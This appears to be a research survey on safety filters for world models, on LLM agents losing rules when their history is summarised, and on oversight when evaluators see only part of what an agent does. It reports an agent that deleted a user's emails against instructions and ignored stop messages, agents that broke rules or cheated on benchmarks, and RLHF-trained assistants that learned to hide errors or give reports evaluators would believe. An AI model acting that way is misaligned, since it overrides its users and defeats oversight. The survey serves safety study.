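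The mutual information between this model's latent state and the safety label was only 0.15, so even after the extra training, the latent state held little information about the temperature. The model still predicted better than the colour-only model. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model with infrared input. Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of a better latent state from that of better predictions. Their results are consistent with the model having learned which actions reduce the risk without learning how hot the wax was.

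The filter that had infrared only in training was more cautious than the filter with an infrared camera. It intervened at an average image brightness of 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208), taking the pan off the heat earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The filter with the camera intervened just before the failure threshold, at an average of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073).

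Requiring a model to predict a signal can matter more than supplying the signal as an input. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in properties such as stiffness. When the model received touch signals but did not have to predict them, a linear readout of its latent state explained none of the variation in stiffness. The readout explained 43% when the model had to predict touch from images alone, and 50% when touch was both an input and a prediction target.

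On recordings from a real robot, the corresponding readout explained 88% of the variation in contact force when the model both received and predicted force. When the model only received force, the readout did worse than guessing the average. An untrained network of the same design scored 91%, so training on visual targets alone had made the force unreadable. However, predicting force from images didn't work on these recordings. An extra training target helps only if the robot's remaining sensors contain some information about that quantity.

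Even when a quantity can be read from the latent state, the model may predict its effects incorrectly. In one model that Tan and colleagues trained, an object's drag could be read from the latent state almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second task, the arm tilted a bottle that might contain rice. A camera can detect rice on the table but not inside the bottle. A touch sensor in the gripper gives some indication of whether the bottle is full. This is a prediction gap because the robot can detect a spill but cannot reliably predict one.

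Before each stretch of movement, the filter used the world model to predict the next 16 time steps and took the highest spill probability in those steps. If this was below a threshold, the robot carried out the first half of the movement and checked again; otherwise, the arm stopped.

Over all test sequences, the colour-only model predicted spills almost as well as the model with touch, with F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991 respectively. But when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues also tilted a full bottle 50 times. For many of the action sequences that caused spills, the colour-only model gave a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

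They keep the world model unchanged and adjust the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that sets a limit from past errors. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of spill-causing sequences. With 50 spill-causing examples, the rule puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted spill probability. A new spill-causing sequence that is statistically like those 50 is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $6/51$, or 11.8%.

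The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter therefore had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. Kim and colleagues then tested each filter on 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones.

| Bottle | Pours allowed, colour only | Pours allowed, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Empty | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

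Both filters let through 14% of the spills, close to the target. But the colour-only filter blocked 41 of the 50 harmless pours, about twice as many as the filter with touch. Calibration kept the missing touch information from causing extra spills by making the filter block more harmless pours.

### Counting the refusals a latent state forces

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues (November 2026) ask how many refusals of safe actions are unavoidable for a given latent state. A cautious filter must refuse safe actions in contaminated cells, which mix safe and unsafe states. These cells can rarely be identified directly from logged data, because two camera images almost never have exactly the same latent state.

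They therefore group transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into bins. A logged transition counts as a hazard if a backup controller could not keep the robot safe after the action. In place of the fiber defect, they measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose bin also contains a hazard.

Suppose a filter makes a single decision for each bin. Let bin $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. To accept no logged hazard, the filter must refuse every bin with $b_j \ge 1$, along with all the safe transitions in it. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

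$$\frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these bins accepts no logged hazard and refuses exactly this share, so no higher minimum is possible.

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 moves. Ten go from the start into the hall and break the vase, 30 make the same move when the vase is already broken, and the other 60 are harmless moves elsewhere. If the latent state records only positions, the first 40 moves share a bin, and the overlap is 30 of the 90 safe moves, or a third. If it also recorded the vase's condition, the overlap would be zero.

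The overlap depends on the bin size. With very small bins, every transition would have its own bin and the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so encoders should be compared only at the same bin size. The proof also covers only the logged data, so a filter of this kind can accept some hazards on new data.

### Three ways to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor towards a goal, and a block sits somewhere in the corridor. The encoders receive two successive camera images plus the ball's position and velocity. The block is visible in the images but does not affect the position and velocity measurements. An action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall before it has braked to a stop. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

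The designs differ in where the safety labels enter:

- **Classifier on the planner's latent state.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict hazards from its latent state of 192 numbers.
- **Labels in world-model training.** The world model also has to predict the safety label, so that the planner and the filter share a latent state shaped partly by safety.
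- **Separate safety encoder.** The planner keeps the original world model, and a second encoder, trained only on the labels, gives the filter its own latent state of 20 numbers. Mootz and colleagues cite Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, as an example of this design.

The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent state and calibrated each one to accept about 2% of hazards. These classifiers can make different decisions within the same bin, so the overlap is not a strict minimum for them.

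Another test used 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it rejects the hazardous action and accepts the safe one. In the final test, the planner ran with each filter. In the table, a "block hazard" is a hazard that would not exist without the block.

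| Measurement | Classifier on planner's latent state | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
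| Runs ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every resolution tested. With half as many groups of latent states, its overlap was 52–54%, and with twice as many it was 37%. The other two designs stayed above 75% throughout.

#### A visible block that the encoder dropped

The planner's latent state did not record the block, although it was in the images. The latent states of the two scenes in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter treated both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. Cao and Bansal's proposed adaptive filter would not have helped before a collision, because it becomes more cautious only when predicted and observed latent states diverge.

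This encoder's training included inverse dynamics, which favours keeping what the robot's actions can change, and the ball cannot move the block. Unlike the temperature of the wax, the missing information was available to any encoder whose training favoured keeping it. The separate encoder kept it in a latent state about a tenth the size.

The calibrated filter on the planner's latent state nevertheless met its 2% target. That target covers all hazards, and most of them evidently involved walls, which a filter can anticipate from the ball's position and velocity. The filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, which the overall rate does not show.

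Adding labels to the world model's training changed little, whereas adding an infrared target in the wax task produced a working fallback. This is possibly because an infrared image gives the encoder much more to learn from than a single yes-or-no label, but neither experiment tested that explanation. Mootz and colleagues trained the combined model only once, with one weighting of the label loss, so a different weighting might have worked better.

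The same small classifier refused 16.1% of safe actions when it used the separate encoder's latent state and 25.9% when it used the full state, which includes the block's position. The full state contains everything relevant, so the separate encoder's lower refusal rate must come partly from putting the information into a form that is easier to learn from. This advantage also depended on the calibration target. When the filters could accept 20% of hazards, all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

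#### What happened when the planner ran

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, it reached as many goals and had far fewer contacts. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that 61% and 68% of the runs with a reachable goal ended with neither a goal nor a contact. The filter on the planner's latent state still reduced contacts with the block, probably because the ball moved so little.

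It may also partly explain why the separate encoder had the most wall contacts of the three, at 6%, since its filter let the ball travel further. That is a small number, about 9 of 150 runs. The separate encoder also used the classifier trained with it in this test, whereas the other designs used the small classifier from the earlier comparison.

A second encoder only helps the filter decide which actions to refuse. The planner still works from a latent state without the block, so it can keep proposing moves into it. The second encoder also depends on the labels. The simulator recorded every contact with the block, but this encoder would not have been trained to keep a hazard that nobody had labelled either.

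All of these results come from one simulated environment and one world model. The calibration data consisted of random actions, and a planner chooses its actions very differently, so the 2% limit does not formally apply to the runs with the planner. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to planned actions, and testing on a physical robot, to future work.

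## Rules and approvals lost when an agent's history is summarised

A language-model agent can lose an instruction it has read in full, much as the maze encoder left out a block that was plainly visible in its images. The agent's state is its text history, and compaction creates a new abstraction of that state each time it replaces old text with a summary.

### The summary as an abstract state

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe how compaction works in many deployed agents. The agent has a fixed prompt $P$ that nobody shortens. When the text exceeds its budget for the $t$-th time, a summariser $C$, usually a language model, reads the previous summary $M_{t-1}$, the history $H_t$ since then and the most recent step $R_t$. It writes a new summary,

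$$M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t),$$

and the agent continues from $P$, $M_t$ and $R_t$. From then on, the summary is the agent's only record of $H_t$, and the next summary builds on it.

Two histories belong to the same cell if they leave the agent with the same summary, prompt and most recent step. The agent then has the same probability of taking any given action after either history. Unlike the delivery robot's map, this abstraction is partly random, because a language model may summarise the same history in different ways.

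Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. The robot's owner writes "wait at the start until I say so", and the model's history is then compacted into a summary. The summary might record that the parcel is aboard, the robot is at the start, and the shortest route goes through the hall. These facts would be true whether or not the owner had made the request. Dropping the request is value-preserving because the request changes neither the robot's possible moves nor the reward for delivery.

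Tuning the summariser for delivery reward would favour summaries that omit the request, because waiting lowers that reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery from the start is worth 9, but only 5.31 if the robot first waits for five moves.

A summary can also lose an approval. If it mentions neither the request nor the owner's later "go ahead", the agent cannot tell whether the owner has agreed. Entering the hall is right only if the owner has agreed, so the cell is contaminated for that move.

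Under the stricter standard proposed in *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a summary is sufficient if the agent acts as it would have with the full history. Such a summary would have to include the request to wait, because an agent that remembered it would wait. But the summariser has to predict what the agent will need. *Slipstream* checks this prediction by letting the agent continue with the full history while the summary is being written, then comparing the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. In tests, there were on average 2.1 such steps for web research and 3.7 for coding. The check could catch a missing request to wait if the robot was already waiting, but it could easily miss the loss of "ask before deleting anything" if the agent spent those few steps reading.

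### The inbox case

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Yue had running on a Mac mini and connected to an email inbox. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and kept going after several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

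Yue attributed the failure to compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". If that is right, the weeks of testing gave little reassurance about the real inbox, because the agent had its full history throughout the tests.

This explanation is plausible, but Yue is its only source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to Yue, and no published log seems to confirm it. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence against Yue's account, because the question repeated the rule. Compaction alone also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that arrived while it was deleting.

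In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with the language model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The test inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and the agent's history was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. They ran the agent up to that point 20 times, then continued each run in five ways, using messages such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion.

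The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The comparison rests on only 20 different summaries, but it supports the mechanism Yue described.

In one run, the summary omitted the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails. Compaction can therefore introduce an instruction that nobody issued, which merging states cannot do.

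Min and Chen found many such additions in 667 summaries that OpenClaw's summariser wrote for tasks in simulated apps. Up to 67.7% of the open to-do items had no source in the previous summary or in anything the apps had returned. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. In 15 of these, the entry had changed the meaning of the task. For example, one user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

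### Rule-breaking before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect across seven models. Each test session starts with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. Ordinary work follows, then a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's next action has the forbidden effect.

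Chen ran 1,323 sessions under several conditions. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% when the agent had never received a rule. The rate after compaction varied widely by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Each model's rate comes from 27 sessions.

Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it remained in the summary and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. These counts include some sessions in which Chen deliberately interfered with compaction, but a check of 81 sessions with three separate judges gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

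In a further test with GLM-5.1, the missing rule caused the violations, not the length of the history. The model never broke the rule when given the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was put back into the same summary.

Compaction increased violations of some rules much more than others. Chen tested five organisation-specific rules, including a $100 spending limit and a ban on emails in any language but English, and violations rose from 0% to 50%. Violations of four general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6 percentage points. Agents never disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging, even after compaction.

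The likely reason is that training already makes models reluctant to break general norms, whereas they know about a company's spending limit only from the text they are given. The request to wait is like the spending limit, since delivering a parcel is fine unless someone has asked the robot not to. A test that covered only general norms would miss most of the effect.

Shorter summaries lose more rules. As Chen reduced the limit on summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. One method that always keeps the oldest part of the history had no violations, but these tests put the rule at the beginning. The method might not keep a request that arrives halfway through.

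### Swapping the summariser and the agent

In most systems, the same model writes the summary and then acts on it. To separate the two roles, Chen had each of three models act on summaries written by itself and by the others. The table gives violation rates for the five organisation-specific rules, with 15 sessions per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
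|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke rules in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used summaries by either of the other two models. Its low rate therefore came mostly from the summaries it wrote rather than from acting more carefully. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. This is slightly overstated, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

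GLM's summaries are not reliable in every system either. When Chen used a summarising component from LangMem, a software library for agent memory, GLM broke the rule in 14 of the 20 sessions. To find out whether an agent will keep to its rules, developers therefore have to test the combination of model, summariser and prompt that it will use.

### Long tasks and real coding sessions

Chen's sessions are short and always include the forbidden request. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that work for hours replicating machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs without their source code (ProgramBench), or training small language models further (PostTrainBench). The researchers varied the compaction threshold, the amount of text that triggers a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

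The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed across compaction thresholds, although GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at higher ones. For the two newer models, the summaries were close to value-preserving in practice. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the files the agents create, which an agent can open if it forgets what it has built.

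The agent cannot recover a rule this way if the rule appeared only in the conversation. ProgramBench has three such rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

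Part of this increase may arise because later summaries come mostly from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which omitted more rules per summary (1.76 and 2.73 on average) than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.51). Claude Opus 4.6 produced fewer of the later summaries because it compacted less often at low thresholds. But a lost rule is also unlikely to return, because each new summary builds on the last.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. They used a language model to extract 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place, and to check whether the next summary conveyed them. It conveyed 81% overall, but the losses were uneven:

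| Type of instruction | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Add this button | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

A second model, used as a judge, found more losses overall (24.5%) but the same contrast between feature requirements and the other two types. The owner's request to wait and Yue's request to approve deletions first are both process instructions.

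#### Did the agents break the rules they had lost?

Salle and colleagues do not show that losing a rule led agents to break it. In their main discussion of ProgramBench, they report that cheating began before the first compaction. Their detailed counts show this mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models usually broke a rule after a summary had omitted it, but their summaries omitted most rules anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

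A better comparison treats each rule after each compaction as a separate case and excludes runs in which the agent had already broken a rule. Agents broke omitted rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and retained rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost instructions that later became relevant, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept, a difference that could also be due to chance. For process instructions alone, agents broke 4 of 7 lost instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, which looks more worrying but rests on very few cases.

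These low rates are consistent with Chen's 30%, because Chen's agents were always asked to do the forbidden thing, whereas a programming agent may work for hours without any reason to use the internet. Half of the instructions lost in the coding sessions never became relevant again. The harm compaction does in practice therefore depends on both how many rules are lost and how often a lost rule would have made a difference.

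### When a rule survives

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions, which they call side constraints. A side constraint is a user's requirement or preference that continues to apply during a session and that someone could remove without changing the main goal, such as "Show me the draft before sending anything." They inserted 15 of these, one at a time, into histories of about 100,000 tokens or more, then compacted the histories.

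On average, only 17% of side constraints survived compaction across eight methods, but results varied widely. Two of the methods shorten the text without writing a summary, and they kept almost nothing. With the OpenClaw prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of side constraints in long research tasks but fewer than 7% in chats that moved between many topics.

Retention also depended on where the instruction appeared in the history. In tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the OpenClaw prompt kept 36% of side constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. This is a problem for rules that people state at the start and expect to apply throughout. Calling the instruction important and repeating it both helped, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

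The coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied had a much higher survival rate, 81%. Wang and colleagues often inserted instructions unrelated to the surrounding text, which may make them easier to lose. But when they tested 126 constraints that arose naturally in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%. The quality of the summariser probably explains part of the gap, since these tests mainly used small or medium-sized open models, while the coding sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

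Compaction was not the only problem. Wang and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The table shows how often it chose correctly. For the last row, the model received a separate list of the user's instructions after the summary.

| What the model had read | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46% | 49% | 51% |
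| Full history with the instruction | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Summary alone | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary and list of instructions | 96% | 96% | 93% |

Even with the full history, the model often failed to follow an instruction from far back. Repeating the instruction after the summary worked much better than leaving the history unsummarised.

### Putting rules back verbatim

The most direct remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to store rules outside the history and reinsert them after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. In Chen's main tests, it reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

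Instructing the summariser to preserve side constraints is less effective than keeping them in a separate list. In Wang and colleagues' chat setting, gpt-oss-120b kept only 1% of side constraints and a smaller model kept 3%. Adding an explicit instruction to preserve them raised these figures to 25% and 38%, while the separate list kept 90%.

Chen's method requires a rule that the system can quote, so it does not cover unstated expectations. Wang and colleagues have a small language model read each user message and pick out lasting instructions to put on a list. They instruct it to ignore anything that concerns only the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. This keeps the list short, but it could also exclude Yue's instruction about one particular inbox, "don't action until I tell you to". The small model also looks for rules only in user messages, so it would miss a company policy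 that the agent had read in a document.

Rules also change. Wang and colleagues describe a list that grows as new instructions arrive, but no step for removing old ones. If the robot's owner says "go ahead", the request to wait could stay on the list and keep the robot at the start. Letting the agent remove rules creates a different problem, because a model cannot reliably verify that a message lifting a rule comes from someone entitled to lift it. Chen argues that such changes need a trusted channel outside the model's text input.

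An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated Yue's rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 continuations. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries were the same as before, so some still described deletion as the task.

Developers can also put rules outside the text that gets compacted. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the software left intact. When the same rule came from the user during the conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code advises users to use the project's main instruction file for any rule that must persist. Rules that load only when the agent opens certain files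 become part of the conversation and are lost when it is compacted.

Anthropic adds that the model treats these instruction files as context, not as enforced settings. To block an action whatever the model decides, the user needs a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. A hook that held back every deletion until Yue confirmed it would have protected the inbox even if the summary had omitted the rule. Hooks work only for rules that a program can check. A program can easily test whether an email address is outside the company, but testing whether the agent has reached a point where its user would want to review the work is much harder.

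## What overseers can see through an agent's abstraction

A confirmation hook, which holds back an action until a person approves it, works only if that person can tell whether the action is harmful. Suppose the delivery robot has to submit each plan to its owner, and it uses its six cells to describe a plan as "start, hall, goal". This description fits both a ground plan in which the robot breaks an intact vase and one in which the vase is already broken. The owner reads the same words either way, so the description gives no reason to approve one plan and refuse the other.

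An owner who values the vase at 3 and thinks it is as likely to be intact as broken would rate the hall at 7.5 and the detour at 7.29, and so would approve the plan. The planner that averages over a cell reaches the same result, but the owner can also go and look at the hall. Asking the robot would not help, because it can't detect whether the vase is intact either.

### Feedback from a partial view

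In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outcomes, a model learns a reward that explains their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the agent sees the full state but the people see only part of it.

Let $\vec s$ be a sequence of ground states, $G(\vec s)$ its true return and $O(\vec s)$ what the evaluator observes. The evaluator has a belief $B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))$ about what really happened, and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher expected return under that belief. With enough comparisons, RLHF then learns

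$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s'),$$

up to a constant. The agent therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under its policy, when it should maximise $J$, the average of $G$.

The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$. Each is zero if there is no excess. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with a truly optimal one. They call it deceptive inflation if the RLHF policy has a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and overjustification if it has a lower average $E^-$ and a lower $J$. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to make a better impression.

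They prove that if observations are deterministic and neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is that for any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-,$$

where the bars denote averages. The RLHF policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so the left side is larger for it. Either $\bar E^+$ must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ must be lower, which is overjustification.

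The delivery robot example can illustrate both. Suppose the robot now sees all 24 ground states, the vase is intact in half of all deliveries, and the owner rates deliveries from a log of positions. The optimal policy takes the detour when the vase is intact and the hall when it is broken, for an average return of 8.145. The policy the robot learns from the owner's ratings depends on how likely the owner thinks it is that a trip through the hall broke an intact vase.

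| Owner's belief | How good a hall trip looks | What the robot learns | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | Always take the hall | Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+$ rises from 0 to 0.75 |
| 80% | 6.6 | Always take the detour | Overjustification: $\bar E^-$ falls from 1.2 to 0, and true value falls to 7.29 |

In both cases, a robot that can see the vase learns to behave like one that cannot. Despite the name, this involves no intention to deceive.

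An owner who knew the robot's policy could avoid this. If the robot enters the hall only when the vase is already broken, a hall trip in the log means the vase was already broken, so the trip deserves a 9. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears for an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

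The paper's examples involve a software assistant whose user sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally or install it while hiding any error messages. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a log with no messages, the assistant learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the user is too suspicious of missing messages, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to read. In small simulations, the assistant switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

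#### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers who know what the evaluator believes can sometimes, but not always, work backwards from the ratings to the true return. For the owner with the 50% belief, a hall trip is worth 6 if the vase was intact and 9 if it was broken. An owner with those values reversed would give the same ratings, because only the average of 7.5 affects them. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the ambiguity. In four small tests where standard RLHF failed, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three, and ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth.

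Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, reduce the ambiguity by assuming that people judge outcomes by adding up a few features. Suppose the owner's features are the value of the delivery and whether the robot broke the vase. The owner believes that a hall trip has features $(9, 0.5)$ and a detour $(7.29, 0)$. If the weights on the features are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the ratings give

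$$9w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 7.5, \qquad 7.29w_1 = 7.29,$$

so $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -3$. The developers have recovered the price of the vase from an owner who never saw it break.

This works because the two believed feature vectors span every combination of features that can really occur, which Lang and Forré prove is sufficient in general. It fails if the owner never thinks of the vase, since the second believed feature is then always 0 and no rating depends on $w_2$. The method also requires a good estimate of the owner's belief, since developers who assumed 25% instead of 50% would calculate a penalty of 6. Lang and Forré suggest using large pre-trained models to represent people's features and beliefs, but leave testing this to future work.

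#### Giving the evaluator more to look at

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, training a second model as a monitor that reads everything the agent did and tries to expose deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent for confirmed ones. The paper proves that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent does best by not deceiving, and that limited verifier errors don't change this. In experiments with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and it still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

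The monitor can only check what is in the record. It could catch an assistant that hid an error message, because the record includes the command that hid it. If the record listed only the positions of objects, the monitor could not tell that a vase had been broken.

Other work relaxes different assumptions. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever people are uncertain, including about consequences that haven't happened yet, such as when an owner rates a delivery before walking into the hall. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants whose actions reduce what a person can observe. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI has private information about the situation and the human has private information about the reward. The reward depends on an outcome both observe, so the model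 leaves out harms neither notices.

### What the agent knows but does not report

An overseer could also question the agent, but this requires the two to share concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how a goal may no longer have a clear meaning after an agent replaces its ontology, the set of things and states it uses to model the world. The agent can't plan for the goal until someone settles what it now means. An owner who tells the six-cell robot to protect the vase has a similar problem, because no set of cells corresponds to "the vase is intact".

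Even when a richer model contains safety-relevant information, that information can be hard for overseers to extract. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the predictor has information about the tampering that the images don't show. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's information. *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

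A reporter can do well in training just by working out what a person would conclude from the images. One proposed fix was to reward answers that are harder to predict, since an honest reporter's answers should reflect details that people can't see. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's latent state as a random seed to pick a situation that fits the images. Its answers are then harder to predict but still don't report what the predictor knows.

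Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize and prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the evaluator marks every answer correctly in training but would make mistakes in some other situation. An agent that gives honest answers and one that gives the answers the evaluator would believe then do equally well in training. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, the outcome is worse, because every fully capable agent learns to reproduce them.

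The theorem shows that training that depends on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, though it could still produce one. The theorem does not apply to methods that examine an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the people's models, so they do not address the problem that de Blanc raised.

Even an honest agent can't report information it never kept. Suppose a robot knows that the vase is intact in 60% of deliveries but can't tell whether it is intact in a particular one. By this definition, its honest answer is always "intact", which is wrong 40% of the time, and training it to be honest can't lower that error rate.

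A tester can distinguish the two problems by comparing situations that differ only in the fact in question. If the agent's internal state is the same in both, there is nothing to elicit. This was nearly the case for the maze planner that Mootz and colleagues tested, whose latent state was almost identical wherever the block stood. If the internal states differ, the information may be there, and the problem is getting an accurate report of it. The same test works for an instruction that a summary may have dropped.

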